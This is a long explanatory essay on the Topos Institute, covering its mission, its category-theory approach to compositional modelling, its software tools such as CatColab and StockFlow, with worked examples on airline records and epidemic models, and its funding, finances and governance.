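# The Topos Institute: its mission and its theory of how mathematics can serve the public

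## What the Topos Institute is and what it sets out to do

The Topos Institute is a non-profit research institute with offices in Berkeley, California, and Oxford, England. Its staff develop category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics that studies how things relate and combine, and they write open-source software that scientists and others can use to build models together. The mathematicians Brendan Fong and David Spivak founded it. Fong, who took his doctorate in computer science at Oxford, is the chief executive. Spivak spent a decade as a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and now leads the institute's research group on collective intelligence.

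The founders incorporated the Topos Institute in October 2019 after ten months of preparation, according to its *Spring 2021 Report* (2021). Its annual report for 2022, *The Journey So Far, and The Path Ahead* (2022), gives November, but the US tax authority's letter to the institute, IRS (2020), fits the October date because it makes the tax exemption effective from 9 October 2019. The institute opened on 1 January 2021 with three people and had ten by September 2022. The Californian organisation reported 19 employees in its *FY24 Form 990*, the tax return for the year to September 2024. Topos Research UK, a legally independent sister organisation with the same mission, dates from July 2024, according to the Charity Commission's *Governing document TOPOS RESEARCH UK*.

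That mission is to "shape technology for public benefit by advancing sciences of connection and integration". The vision behind it is "a world where the systems that surround us benefit us all". On its current home page, the Topos Institute names the problems it has in mind: risks from emerging technologies, public and global health, and the climate crisis. On an earlier home page, it also claimed that the infrastructure of the future should belong to the public. These ambitions are unusual for a group of category theorists, and understanding why they hold them requires some idea of what category theory does.

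### Category theory and compositionality

A category consists of objects, arrows between them (called morphisms), and a rule for combining arrows that meet end to end. Wolchover's 2026 Quanta Magazine column, *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?*, uses chess as an example. The objects are the legal positions, and a move is an arrow from one position to the next. If White's move leads from position A to position B, and Black's reply leads from B to C, the two combine into an arrow from A to C. Strictly, the arrows are sequences of moves, including a sequence of zero moves from each position to itself.

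Moves must combine in a way that doesn't depend on how they are grouped. Playing the first two moves and then the third has the same result as playing the first and then the other two. In symbols, if *f*, *g* and *h* are three moves in order, *h* ∘ (*g* ∘ *f*) = (*h* ∘ *g*) ∘ *f*. None of this depends on what the pieces are made of. The mathematician Tom Leinster told Wolchover that a black king could just as well be a saltshaker, because what makes it a king is how it moves and what it can capture.

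The objects of a category can be anything, such as tables in a database or stages of a disease, so the same definition applies in many fields. A functor is a map from one category to another that preserves how arrows combine, so it translates between two descriptions while keeping the way the parts fit together.

Fong and Spivak (2018) wrote the textbook *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* before founding the institute. It describes compositionality as occurring wherever systems or relationships combine to form new ones. A compositional method describes a whole by its parts and the rule for joining them, so different people can build and check the parts separately. This makes the approach attractive for modeling something as large as an epidemic or an aircraft.

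The textbook opens with a warning, though, about what descriptions leave out. In a version of its first example, a disease passes along any chain of contacts between three people, Ann, Bob and Cy. One clinic's records link Ann to Bob, and another's link Bob to Cy. Based on its own records, each clinic would say the disease cannot pass from Ann to Cy, but the combined records show that it can. The clinics' yes-or-no answers are not enough to work this out, because they omit the contacts with Bob. Fong and Spivak call such surprises generative effects, and they arise when an observation preserves too little of the structure it observes. Category theory offers an exact way to state what a description preserves, but the modeller must still choose what to preserve, and a bad choice will produce a well-formed model that gives the wrong answer.

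### Two worries about the world

Mark C. Taylor's *The Moment of Complexity*, a book on the growth of networks, led Spivak to applied category theory, the use of category theory outside pure mathematics. He read it in 2007 and concluded that a more connected world would be harder to understand and therefore harder to steer. In *A networked world*, Spivak (2015) recalls wanting a mathematical account of meaningful information and of how two people with differently wired brains can share it.

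Spivak started with databases because they store information. A database has a schema, which defines the kinds of things it holds and how they are linked, and an instance, which is the data that fills it. Spivak treated the schema as a category, in which "person" and "mother" might be objects and "has a mother" an arrow. He treated the instance as a functor that assigns a set of examples to each object. He later learned that Rosebrugh and others had had the idea before him. One practical advantage, listed in *Databases are categories* (Spivak, 2010), is a principled way to move data from one schema to another.

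Beyond tidy databases, he hoped that ordinary people would write down what they knew in labelled diagrams, which he called ologs, and link their diagrams to those of others. He thought that people with a more accurate picture of the world would be more successful, that others would want to connect to them, and that people would therefore benefit from being honest. No theorem about functors supports this prediction about human behaviour, and people also connect to those who flatter them.

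The diagrams also had a mathematical limit. Spivak could draw the steps of a recipe but struggled to express that each step is itself a recipe, which led him towards the mathematics of nested systems. In the Topos Institute's *A 15-year history of my research program, in 10 minutes* (2022), he describes his path from databases, through interacting dynamical systems, to polynomial functors, which he sees as a single theory covering all the earlier work.

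The other worry was ecological. John Baez, a mathematical physicist at the University of California, Riverside, who later became an adviser to Topos, had worked on quantum gravity and pure mathematics for decades before he began to think about the state of the planet. In *Network Theory (Part 1)*, Baez (2011) wished for a "green mathematics" that would do for biology and ecology what traditional mathematics does for physics. He had noticed that electrical engineers, chemists and ecologists kept reinventing the same kinds of diagram, and he thought category theory could turn these diagrams into structures one can prove theorems about. He acknowledged that mathematics might lose its power when applied to a living cell or the whole Earth. Fong says in a note to his interview in FreakTakes' *A Category Theory-Inspired BBN* (2025) that climate change led him to graduate school, by way of Baez's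 Azimuth Project.

### The theory of change

A theory of change is an organisation's account of the steps by which its activities are supposed to produce the outcome it wants. Topos published one in March 2022, in the Topos Institute's *So, what’s the plan?* (2022), a post introducing its first strategic plan. It called the theory "emerging" and divided it into three parts, which contain four premises:

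1. Technology is a major lever on society.
2. Powerful technology rests on deep understanding, which people express in mathematics and refine through empirical science.
3. Human lives increasingly depend on connected systems such as the internet, AI infrastructure and the climate, so the technologies that deal with them need a robust mathematics of systems.
4. Values must steer the whole endeavour, from the choice of research questions to changes of course when a technology threatens to do harm.

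Topos drew a three-step plan from these premises. The first step is to create a mathematical science of communication, cooperation and "integrated cognition". The second is to deploy that science through publicly oriented tools, as a foundation for solving problems such as safe AI or coordination around climate change. The third is to ensure public benefit by anticipating the tools' effects and engaging the public. The post is short and argues only lightly for the premises, so readers have to work out what each one requires.

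Few people would dispute that technology changes societies, and Topos can cite instant messaging and personalised social media as examples. But its plan depends on a stronger claim, that the problems it names persist partly because people lack good tools for understanding them together. This is sometimes true. Wolchover reports that Nate Osgood, a computer scientist who worked on Canada's pandemic response, was frustrated that existing software did not let experts from different fields combine what they knew. But people can also understand one another and still want different things. Wolchover sees little that mathematics can do about the inadequate political response to climate change, and a better shared model of the climate would not settle who should pay to protect it.

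The premise about mathematics has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading, that every powerful technology has some mathematics inside it, is true but gives no reason to expect much from new mathematics. The plan needs the strong reading, that tools are worse than they could be because the right mathematics is missing, and that users would gain enough from having it to justify switching. Climate modelling is an awkward case for the strong reading. Baez and others told Wolchover that applied category theorists have no foothold in that field, partly because the existing models work well enough even though scientists have patched them together loosely. In the interview with FreakTakes, Fong compares the tool he wants to build to the spreadsheet. The comparison conveys the ambition well, but offices adopted the spreadsheet because accountants found it easy to use, and it needed hardly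 any new mathematics.

A mathematics of systems is worth having only if power grids, epidemics and companies share enough structure for one theory to help with all of them. Describing each of them with a category is easy, but specialists must also be able to use the theory to learn something their own methods do not show, or to catch errors those methods miss. Baez gave Wolchover a modest example: in conventional software a modeller can type the number 35 without indicating whether it means dollars, people or doses of a drug. A categorical model keeps these apart, as do some ordinary programming languages. Baez was much less confident about the biosphere, and fifteen years after his first post he still thought that the mathematics for understanding living systems did not exist. The premise looks safest where specialists already have formal models, meaning descriptions precise enough for a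 computer to check or run, but have trouble joining them.

If its values are to steer the work, someone at Topos has to foresee what an abstract result will make possible, and the institute has to be willing to drop or redirect research because of it. This is hard to foresee in fundamental research, whose uses may appear decades later and come from other people. Open publication makes it harder, since anyone may use a free textbook or an open-source library. Fong and Spivak conceded in 2018 that people can use category theory, like any tool, for purposes the two of them do not share, and they asked readers to do something with it that they would call "good". By 2022 the institute had also created a role for a doctoral researcher in technology ethics, and in its annual report it acknowledged that it needed more strength in the humanities and public policy. The best evidence that its values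 steer the work would be a research project that Topos changed or abandoned on ethical grounds.

### Four pillars

The *Topos Strategic Plan* for 2025–2028 keeps the three steps, with revised wording, and adds the upkeep of the institution as a fourth pillar.

In mathematical systems science, researchers study communication, cooperation and collective sense-making. They take guidance from questions that arise in practice, from the traditions of category theory and from what the strategic plan calls "our personal senses of meaning and fun". The software pillar covers open-source tools for people who know no advanced mathematics, such as CatColab, in which users build formal models together. Under the public benefit pillar, staff are to work with people who deal directly with issues such as public health, climate change and poverty, and to reflect on the social effects of research while it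 is under way. The institutional pillar covers staff, governance and money.

Topos gives the four equal emphasis and believes it can achieve its mission only by succeeding in all of them, because each supports the others. Mathematics supplies ideas for the tools, and people who use the tools raise questions that the mathematicians would not have thought to ask. Topos also describes its relationships with partner communities as its core mechanism for finding out whether the research serves society. A stable institution can maintain software for years. Fong told FreakTakes that academic incentives work against such maintenance, and that a start-up could maintain software but cannot take on the same depth of technical risk.

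The design is coherent and demanding. If Topos is right that it needs all four, it can't make up for tools that nobody uses by proving excellent theorems, or for failing to learn whom its tools help by making them popular.

### Collective sense-making

The current plan uses the term "collective sense-making" in place of the 2022 plan's "integrated cognition". On its page about its work, the Topos Institute defines sense-making as "the process of turning raw experience and data into narratives and understanding". It is collective when people with different perspectives do it together. Topos argues that they need some shared sense of what the world is like before they can form common goals, and that they should expect to keep disagreeing. This position is more cautious than Spivak's in 2015, when he wrote of unifying humanity's understanding on matters of fact.

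In *An account of sense-making* (2022), Spivak and his colleague James Dama try to describe what happens when somebody makes sense of something. They imagine two pupils in a mathematics class. One copies everything the teacher writes. The other tests a puzzling formula with small numbers, gets frustrated, and eventually sees that it follows from a rule the teacher has just given. The next day, the second pupil notices a mistake on the blackboard that the first has copied. Spivak and Dama compare the second pupil's progress to the evolution of sight, in which cells first react to light separately and the organism only later coordinates their reactions into a single response. They call the essay informal, and Dama calls his part of it a "just-so story". The analogy explains why Topos cares so much about coordination, but it gives no way to measure whether a group has become better at making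 sense of things.

Fong's example in the FreakTakes interview is closer to the institute's daily work. An oceanographer and an atmospheric physicist both need water in their models, but the physicist thinks mostly of vapour and clouds and has less use for ice. To build a climate model together, they must map one notion of water onto the other, and each notion consists of relations to other things. Topos wants software that keeps track of these relations. It also wants the software's users to remember that technology "cannot substitute for what must be done by people". A program can record a proposed translation between the two notions of water and work out its consequences, but the scientists must first be willing to explain to each other what they mean, and they must still decide whether the translation is good.

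## How compositional mathematics is meant to become shared modelling tools

In Fong's example, an oceanographer and an atmospheric physicist could agree on every measurement and still be unable to combine their models. He told FreakTakes that a single concept in one model may correspond to a web of relations in the other, and that someone has to track this correspondence as both models change.

Climate science has this problem on a much larger scale. Fong describes climate models with millions of lines of code, often in Fortran, written by thousands of scientists over half a century. The code lists computational steps, so a reader must infer from them what the scientists assumed about the sea or the air. He and his interviewer also discuss aircraft makers, which sometimes keep retired engineers on retainer because nobody else remembers the reasons for an old design decision.

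### Like a spreadsheet, but stricter

The software that Fong compares to the spreadsheet would hold models from many fields and record how they overlap. Spreadsheet users must turn their problem into numbers and formulas, but Fong wants people to keep the concepts they use at work. They would describe what is true in the world instead of spelling out a procedure, as programmers usually do. The first users would be scientists and engineers, because they are used to writing down the concepts behind their work. Fong thinks the tools might one day help someone run a coffee shop or plan a wedding.

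In *Changing the frame* (2026), an essay in an online notebook of the research lab Ink & Switch, Topos researcher Evan Patterson considers why people like spreadsheets so much. Every formal model has a frame, meaning the concepts, language and rules within which people write it. The frame of a spreadsheet is extremely loose, since any cell can hold a number, a name or a formula. Patterson thinks most people would rather muddle through than be unable to express something in their software. This looseness causes problems later, because the designer's assumptions go unrecorded and a colleague's small edit can violate them without warning. Excel is also notorious for turning other entries into dates.

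A relational database has a strict frame, its schema, and rejects data that does not fit. But changing the schema of a working database usually takes a mix of commands and custom code, which frustrates even professional programmers. Patterson proposes to keep frames strict and make them easy to change, and he thinks the spread of language models makes this more urgent.

His account complicates the comparison with the spreadsheet, which people adopted partly for the freedom that Topos wants to limit. The plan can work only if changing a frame becomes so easy that people do not miss that freedom.

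### Checking flight records

Patterson's example uses a sample of airline itineraries that the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics publishes every quarter. A ticket covers a whole itinerary, a market covers one direction of travel, and a coupon covers a single flight. The schema has an arrow MktID from Coupon to Market, an arrow ItinID from Market to Ticket, and a second arrow named ItinID from Coupon directly to Ticket.

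Suppose that one traveller flies from Boston to Denver, changing planes in Chicago, and another flies from Denver to Seattle. The invented records for tickets t1 and t2 look like this:

| Coupon | Flight | MktID | ItinID |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | Boston to Chicago | m1 | t1 |
| c2 | Chicago to Denver | m1 | t1 |
| c3 | Denver to Seattle | m2 | t2 |

| Market | Journey | ItinID |
|---|---|---|
| m1 | Boston to Denver | t1 |
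| m2 | Denver to Seattle | t2 |

These records are an instance of the schema, or a functor from the schema to sets. The functor assigns the set {c1, c2, c3} to Coupon, {m1, m2} to Market and {t1, t2} to Ticket, and a function to each arrow. For example, MktID sends c1 and c2 to m1, and c3 to m2.

A coupon and its market should belong to the same ticket. Patterson writes this rule as MktID;ItinID = ItinID, where the semicolon means "and then". From coupon c2, MktID leads to m1 and ItinID then leads to t1. The direct ItinID arrow from c2 also leads to t1.

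If someone changes the ticket in the row for c2 from t1 to t2, a basic check that every link leads to an existing record finds nothing wrong, because t2 exists. With the rule in the schema, the checker marks c2, since the route through the market leads to t1 and the direct route leads to t2. In mathematical terms, the altered table is no longer a functor from the schema to sets, because a functor must turn equal paths into equal functions. The checker does not identify which link is wrong, since c2 may belong to t2 and somebody may have entered the wrong market.

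Once the records obey the rule, the ItinID column for coupons is redundant. Patterson replaces it with a formula that follows the other two links, so nobody can enter a contradictory ticket again. He adds further rules, for instance that every ticket has at least one market and that all coupons and markets in an itinerary have the same reporting carrier. A competent programmer could write each of these checks for an ordinary database, but category theory has more to offer when the schema itself has to change.

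### Moving data to a new schema

In the original files, each record has its own columns for the state and country of the origin airport, so the fact that Denver is in Colorado is entered many times, and any of those entries could be wrong. To avoid this, Patterson makes Airport a separate type with its own columns. Coupon and Market each have two arrows to Airport, Origin and Dest, and Ticket has one, Origin.

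A map between schemas shows how the two versions correspond. Here the map *F*: *A* → *B* goes from the old schema *A* to the new schema *B*. It sends Coupon to Coupon, and it sends the old column OriginState to the path in *B* that follows Origin to the airport and then reads its State. An instance *J* of *B* is a functor from *B* to sets, so *J* ∘ *F* is a functor from *A* to sets, which is the same data in the old format. For c3, the old column reads Colorado, because c3's origin is Denver, whose state is Colorado. Anyone who has defined the map can translate every record from the new format to the old without writing more code.

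Translating from the old format to the new takes more thought. The old files have columns about airports but no Airport table, so the modeller must specify when two records refer to the same airport, for example when they have the same airport code. If two records with Denver's code list different states, someone must correct one of them before Airport can have a single State column. Mathematicians have standard constructions for carrying data forwards along a map, but these rely on the rules the modeller supplies.

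A translation between the oceanographer's and the physicist's notions of water would be a map of this kind, though some parts of one model might have no counterpart in the other.

Applied category theorists have studied such migrations for about fifteen years. Patterson concedes in the Ink & Switch essay that usable technology has been slower to arrive, and that the earlier tools he helped write are awkward even for programmers.

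### Joining two epidemic models

Scientists also need to join models of different things, such as the spread of a disease and a vaccination campaign. Some epidemiologists draw such models as stock-and-flow diagrams. A stock is a quantity, such as the number of susceptible people, and a flow moves people from one stock to another. Links show which stocks affect the rate of a flow.

*Compositional Modeling with Stock and Flow Diagrams* (Baez, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that existing programs for these diagrams did not support composition, so users had to pass data files from one model to another or build a third model that contained both. The paper proposes "open" diagrams, in which the modeller marks some stocks as places where the diagram can connect to others. To join two open diagrams, the modeller declares that a stock in one is the same as a stock in the other.

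The equations then follow from the rule that a stock's rate of change is its total inflow minus its total outflow. Let *S* be the number of susceptible people, *I* the number of infectious people and *N* the whole population. In the infection model, people leave the susceptible stock at a rate of β*SI*/*N*, where β measures how fast the disease spreads. In the vaccination model, they leave it at a rate of *rS*, where *r* is the vaccination rate. Some illustrative values are *S* = 990, *I* = 10, *N* = 1,000, β = 0.3 per day and *r* = 0.01 per day.

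- Infection: 0.3 × 990 × 10 / 1,000 = 2.97 people per day.
- Vaccination: 0.01 × 990 = 9.9 people per day.

Once the modeller joins the two diagrams at *S*, both flows drain the same stock, so d*S*/d*t* = −2.97 − 9.9 = −12.87 people per day.

Baez and colleagues prove that joining the diagrams and then deriving the equations gives the same result as deriving each diagram's equations and then joining those. The step from diagrams to equations is a functor, and this is how it preserves composition. Two teams can each maintain their own half and rejoin the halves whenever one changes.

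Deciding what the models should share is harder. If they share only the susceptible stock, vaccinated people can never be infected, so the joined model assumes a perfect vaccine. The larger example in the paper, a simplified version of a COVID-19 model used in Canada, avoids this assumption. It joins a model of infection and hospital care, a model of vaccination and a model of cases without symptoms. The vaccination model includes flows from the vaccinated stocks to the newly infected one. A modeller had to add those flows, because joining two models doesn't create interactions that are missing from both.

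Totals can also go wrong when models are combined. If the campaign has reached 200 of the 1,000 people and the infection model still calculates *N* by adding up its own stocks, it will divide by 800 instead of 1,000 and overstate the infection flow by a quarter. StockFlow, the software package that accompanies the paper, lets models share totals as well as stocks, but the modeller must remember to use this feature.

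*Compositional System Dynamics* (2025) describes another advantage, which is that modellers could calibrate the parts, check their units and test them with extreme values before joining them. Sharing stocks is only one way to join models. In the online discussion *Category Theory*, Baez (2025) wrote that Osgood kept pressing for a directed way of joining them, in which the value of a stock in one model determines a flow in another. Baez believed that none of the group's software for stock-and-flow diagrams could do this yet.

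### From AlgebraicJulia to CatColab

StockFlow belongs to AlgebraicJulia, a family of open-source libraries based on category theory and written in the Julia programming language. For several years AlgebraicJulia was Topos's main way of turning mathematics into software. Researchers implemented papers in applied category theory as libraries, hoping working scientists would use them.

*Introducing CatColab* (Topos Institute, 2024) explains why Topos changed course. Most of the libraries required users to learn a good deal of category theory, as well as Julia and scientific computing. Other programmers might have built friendlier applications on these libraries, but the same learning curve kept them from doing so, with the exception of ModelCollab. Topos therefore decided to build "the first approachable, useful, flexible killer app of category theory" itself. Work on the older project continued,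 and Patterson, Lynch and colleagues released a new version of its core library, *AlgebraicJulia/Catlab.jl*, in March 2026.

CatColab runs in a web browser, and several people can edit the same notebook at once. They fill in structured cells, so they cannot draw an arrow of a kind that their modelling language does not allow. The design separates four things, which the Topos Institute's *CatColab* page and Cuffaro (2026), in *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab*, define along these lines:

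- A **logic** is a modelling language for one kind of problem, such as database schemas or stock-and-flow diagrams.
- A **model** is a particular description in that language, such as the schema with Coupon, Market and Ticket.
- An **instance** fills a model with data, such as the three coupons and their links.
- An **analysis** computes something from a model or an instance, such as a picture, a simulation or the commands that create a database.

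Most scientific programs mix the model with the analysis. The Topos Institute's *Declarative Models and Collaborative Modeling* (2024) gives the example of a rocket engineer who assumes that a fin is perfectly rigid. The program's numbers depend on this assumption, but the assumption itself may appear only in a paper or a comment. If the fin turns out to bend, someone has to remember which results to recalculate. When the model is separate from the analysis, the engineer can declare the assumption where colleagues will see it and run several analyses on the same declaration. Topos also wants users to be able to find out who made an assumption, why, and how much the result depends on it.

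The underlying mathematics has already saved CatColab's programmers some work. Molecular biologists draw regulatory networks to show how molecules promote or inhibit the activity of genes. Analysts of social and economic systems draw causal loop diagrams to show which quantities raise or lower others. Both kinds of diagram consist of things joined by positive and negative arrows, so CatColab uses the same code for both and changes only what the user sees. This is modest evidence that a general theory can reduce the work of building specialised tools.

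### The releases of 2026

In January 2026 the Topos Institute wrote in *CatColab v0.4* (2026) that CatColab had reached the stage where serious conversations with experts from other disciplines could start. The new release let users put one model inside another for the first time, though only in some logics. In the announcement's example, a small predator–prey model appears twice in a larger one, once for foxes and rabbits and once for rabbits and grass, with the rabbits shared.

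Version 0.5 followed in March and extended this to Petri nets, diagrams of processes that use up some things and produce others. On 1 June, the Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) introduced version 0.6, which did the same for stock-and-flow diagrams. CatColab users could then join an infection model to a vaccination model, four years after the StockFlow paper. Version 0.6 also lets users write their own equations, as long as they are polynomial, and go back through a time-stamped history of their edits.

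Some of the improvements to CatColab came from use. In *Extending mass-action semantics, Part 1*, Hosgood (2026) describes rebuilding a published model of immunity to respiratory viruses as a diagram, typing the code by hand. He drew arrows in the wrong direction, missed terms and created a box called "inteferon" alongside one called "interferon". CatColab's structured cells would have prevented some of these mistakes, but the program allowed only one rate for each process in a Petri net. The infection step needed two, one for the loss of virus and one for the conversion of healthy cells into infected ones. Topos has since added support for multiple rates. Hosgood, a mathematician at Topos, was an unusually well-prepared user, so his experience is weak evidence of how an immunologist would get on.

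The June release connects CatColab to AlgebraicJulia, but only through a proof of concept that turns a diagram into tables. Simulations of individual agents, and of fluids and other physical fields, were still planned. In July, Cuffaro presented a way to run the physical simulations from CatColab, and noted that the program stores the instances they use without checking them because the theory of these instances is incomplete.

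Translation between logics matters most for Fong's two scientists, who may not use the same kind of model. Topos promised it "soon" in October 2024, but neither the January nor the June announcement includes it. Topos published a post, *From food chains to ODEs by model migration*, on 23 November 2026, so work on it continues. Topos has never claimed that such translations will be complete. A stock-and-flow diagram with suitable signs can be turned into a causal loop diagram by discarding its links. The reverse translation can be done automatically in two ways, by linking every flow to every stock or by adding no links, but a scientist would seldom want either.

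### What a checker cannot settle

A model can satisfy all its rules and still be wrong. Suppose a clerk reassigns coupon c2 to both market m2 and ticket t2. Both routes from c2 now lead to t2, and every market still has a coupon. The checker therefore reports no error, even though the Boston traveller never held that ticket.

Hosgood ran into a subtler case in the immunity model. Infected cells produce virus, produce interferon (a protein that hinders infection) and die, all at rates that depend on the number of infected cells. A modeller can draw this as one, two or three processes and get exactly the same equations, so comparing their solutions with patients' data could not show which drawing is right. Hosgood chose three separate processes and admitted that he didn't know enough biology to tell whether this was right. The diagram was still useful because, unlike the equations, it contained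 a specific claim that an immunologist could reject.

Topos acknowledges in its post on declarative models that many assumptions will remain implicit, and that people will always need informal reasoning to connect a computer's output with the world.

People who share a model can still disagree about values. Two health officials might accept the same joined model of infection and vaccination and use it to compare two orders in which to vaccinate people. If one order prevents more deaths and the other reopens schools sooner, the officials can agree on both forecasts and still choose differently.

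## How the tools are meant to reach the public: organisation, funding and results

Health officials can use a joined model only if somebody writes the software, keeps it working for years and offers it on terms they can accept. Fong doubts that universities or start-ups will do this for the kind of tool he has in mind. He explained why in the 2025 interview with FreakTakes, a newsletter about how research organisations work.

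### Why a non-profit

A university might pay for the mathematics, but it gives researchers little credit for maintaining a program and supporting its users. Fong wants Topos to do basic research without measuring success by publications. In *Advancing the future of the internet by making math more inclusive*, a profile published by Mozilla, which supported his work on AlgebraicJulia, he complains that academics solve hard problems for their own sake and publish to impress one another. He also objects that tenure and prizes go to individuals and that departments often hire for breadth, so researchers who want to work together every day seldom get jobs in the same place.

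The interviewer made most of the argument against start-ups, and Fong agreed. Venture investors often want a market worth about a billion dollars and prefer risks that a firm can resolve within a couple of years. Nobody can promise that a new theory of how models combine will be ready in that time. Fong added that Topos wants to produce public goods and does not have to ask what is best for investors.

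The interviewer's model for Topos is Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), a contractor that worked on the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. Such an organisation takes on research contracts but chooses ones that advance its own technical vision. Fong also wants research and product development in the same organisation, so that each can inform the other.

This argument about incentives does not show that university researchers cannot do the work. Baez and Osgood both hold university posts, and some of Topos's federal research money reaches it through the University of Florida. Topos can add paid staff who keep improving the software after the paper is out, as it has done with AlgebraicJulia and CatColab.

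### Contracts and grants

A contract usually begins with a programme manager at a company or a public agency, such as the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) or the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds Topos's work on AI safety. The manager gets to know Topos through its papers and conversations with its staff, then asks for a proof of concept in a field such as epidemiology or systems biology. Topos studies the field, often with specialists, and builds software for it on top of its core libraries. At the time of the interview, Topos had held only ten contracts.

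Contracts keep the mathematicians close to practical problems, but they can pull them away from general theory. Fong said some collaborations had struggled because the specialists wanted to tune the work too closely to their own field. He estimated that at least half the money from the early DARPA contracts paid for work that Topos would have pursued anyway with an undirected grant, and wants to bring that share as close to 100% as possible.

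The estimate is rough and comes from the person who ran the contracts. By that estimate, up to half of the money went to work that Topos did mainly because a client wanted it. Fong argues that new questions come from clients' problems, so this work need not be waste. The goal of 100% is therefore a little odd. Topos might reach it by finding perfectly matched partners, or by no longer letting its partners change its plans.

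Fong seems aware of the tension. When the interviewer asked what he would do with $50 million over seven years, he said it was too early for that much money. He said he would like about $10 million for groundwork on the modelling software and would keep seeking contracts, because scarce funding keeps Topos in touch with people who have concrete needs. About a third of its funding has been undirected. Early donors included Ilyas Khan, the founding chair of the board, and the technology entrepreneurs Jaan Tallinn and Jed McCaleb.

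### Income and reserves

By September 2022 Topos had raised over $5 million, according to its annual report for that year. About 65% came from competitive research grants, largely from the US federal government, and 35% from private donors. Topos's tax returns show only about $2.6 million in income for the same period, probably because Topos counted multi-year awards in full when it won them, while its accountants count most government money only as Topos does the work.

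The figures below come from the Topos Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024 and its *Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025, which include the British organisation.

| Year to September | Income | From governments | From private sources | US federal share of income | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.97m | $0.87m | $1.08m | 44% | $1.70m |
| 2024 | $1.83m | $0.98m | $0.80m | 53% | $1.90m |
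| 2025 | $2.72m | $1.77m | $0.92m | 34% | $2.46m |

Governments provided 65% of Topos's income in 2025 and private sources 34%, almost the same split as in 2022. Nearly all the government money was American in 2024, but almost half came from outside the United States in 2025. Topos Research UK had an income of about $755,000 in its first accounting period, including $582,000 in government grants and $96,000 from its sister organisation in California.

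The auditors call Topos Research UK a "wholly-owned subsidiary", while the website describes the two organisations as legally independent. Companies House, the British company register, lists Topos Research UK as a company limited by guarantee, without share capital (*Company Overview for TOPOS RESEARCH UK (15823588)*), so ownership here presumably means control.

Topos has small financial reserves. In September 2025 it had about $1.03 million in unrestricted net assets, enough for five months at that year's rate of spending. It could earn a further $2.4 million from conditional awards over the next two years. In 2022 it had hoped to raise $10 million over three years to grow "guided only by our long-term vision and mission". Its income over those years was about $6.5 million, including $2.8 million from private sources. The current strategic plan calls for a capable fundraising team, but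 the two organisations together reported only $3,618 in fundraising costs for 2025.

### Military, oil and cryptocurrency money

Most of the US government money Topos receives comes from the Department of Defense. In the year to September 2023, Topos spent $871,304 in federal awards, all but $13,300 of it from the department, according to the Topos Institute's *Single Audit Reports* (2024). The following year the department provided the entire $978,619, according to the Topos Institute's *Single Audit Reports* (2025). That was more than half of the institute's income. About $619,000 of it came from an Air Force science programme, and the rest came through the University of Florida. The Topos Institute's *Research Software Engineer* advertisement, for a post starting in early 2023, lists the funding as "Federal DOD and industry research grants".

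A funder may influence which questions get attention. This is a more reasonable worry than the military source of the money itself, since armed forces have long paid for basic research and Air Force funding does not turn a theorem into a weapon. The FreakTakes interviewer remarked that Topos can tackle hard problems only where an agency such as DARPA or ARIA will pay, and Fong broadly agreed. His estimate about the DARPA contracts partly addresses this worry, because a funder has not redirected work that would have happened anyway. It leaves open who will be best placed to use the results. Although Topos publishes its software openly, an air force has more engineers to adapt it than a county health department does.

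The oil company Chevron is an awkward funder for an institute that names the climate crisis among its concerns. In its 2022 annual report, Topos listed Chevron among its supporters, without giving an amount, and described a two-year collaboration with the company, Carnegie Mellon University and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The partners were to adapt AlgebraicJulia for managing engineering projects, which Topos presented as a sign of the software's flexibility. That flexibility also means the software could help build oil platforms as easily as wind farms.

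Topos's fullest explanation of a funding decision concerns FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022 amid allegations of severe financial mismanagement. Three months earlier, the exchange's charitable foundation had awarded Topos $30,000 towards a research retreat. *Statement on Topos and the FTX Foundation* (2022), published within about a week of the collapse, announced that Topos was declining the grant and returning the money in full because FTX's actions, as Topos understood them, were not in line with the institute's values. Topos had received no other money from the foundation.

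The accounts for September 2023 still include a $30,000 debt labelled "grant refunding", which Topos paid the following year. They do not name the recipient, but the amount matches.

Returning the money was the right decision and a fairly easy one, since the grant came to about 2% of that year's income and FTX was already in disgrace. It is some evidence that Topos will give up money because of its values. The statement gives no general rule about which funders to refuse, so it offers no standard for judging the military and Chevron money. Judging by the titles, it is also the only post on the Topos Institute's blog about a particular source of funds.

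### Keeping the benefit public

The Topos Institute promises in its current plan that its tools will be open source and that users will control their data and be able to extend the software. It also rules out advertising to users and vendor lock-in, where customers cannot leave a supplier because their work depends on its product.

AlgebraicJulia and CatColab are open source, so other people could maintain them if Topos closed. This is good protection against lock-in, but it is incomplete, because someone who wants to leave CatColab also needs another program that can read her models, and open code does not supply one. In its plan, Topos promises to fund the software in a way that aligns its interests with those of its users. This matters because maintenance costs money every year and free software brings in none by itself.

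Ethics within research has been harder to establish. In 2022 the visiting doctoral student Alejandra Arciniegas and Fong reviewed four strategies that technology institutes use to keep research accountable to the public good. Topos has also hosted talks on technology ethics, and it says it chooses projects with concrete social problems in mind. Its *Research ethics* page describes the design of its first staff post for a research ethicist, who would bring the history, sociology and anthropology of technology into the research team.

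Topos advertised this ethics post in its *Call for Applications*, when it had a team of 12 and had raised over $7 million. Its *Get Involved* page still listed the vacancy in 2024. By late 2026 its *Jobs* page listed posts for a postdoctoral researcher and software engineers, but no ethics post. Topos announced a new director of research on its blog in 2023 but has posted no similar announcement for an ethicist. It may have filled the post quietly or let it lapse, but there is no public sign that anyone on the staff has the job of objecting to a project.

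Financial oversight is stronger. The Topos Institute's *Legal information* page links to accounts, audits and tax returns, and names the four members of an audit committee: Brandon Liu, David Balaban, Grace Lyo and Mai Nguyen. Charity Navigator, which rates American charities, gives Topos full marks for having such a committee and for making no loans to its officers. The auditors of its federal awards found nothing wrong for 2023. For 2024 they questioned $3,494 in costs and reported a significant deficiency in how Topos screened expenses charged to the government. Topos accepted the finding and published a list of corrections with dates.

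Its tax return for that year lists five voting board members, four of them independent. The tax authority's test of independence mostly concerns pay and business dealings, so donors can count as independent. Three of the board's outside members, Khan, Wesley Phoa and Edward Kmett, are on the 2022 list of donors. Khan was also chief executive of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company on the same list. Small charities often have boards like this, but people who have paid for a project may be slow to conclude that it isn't working.

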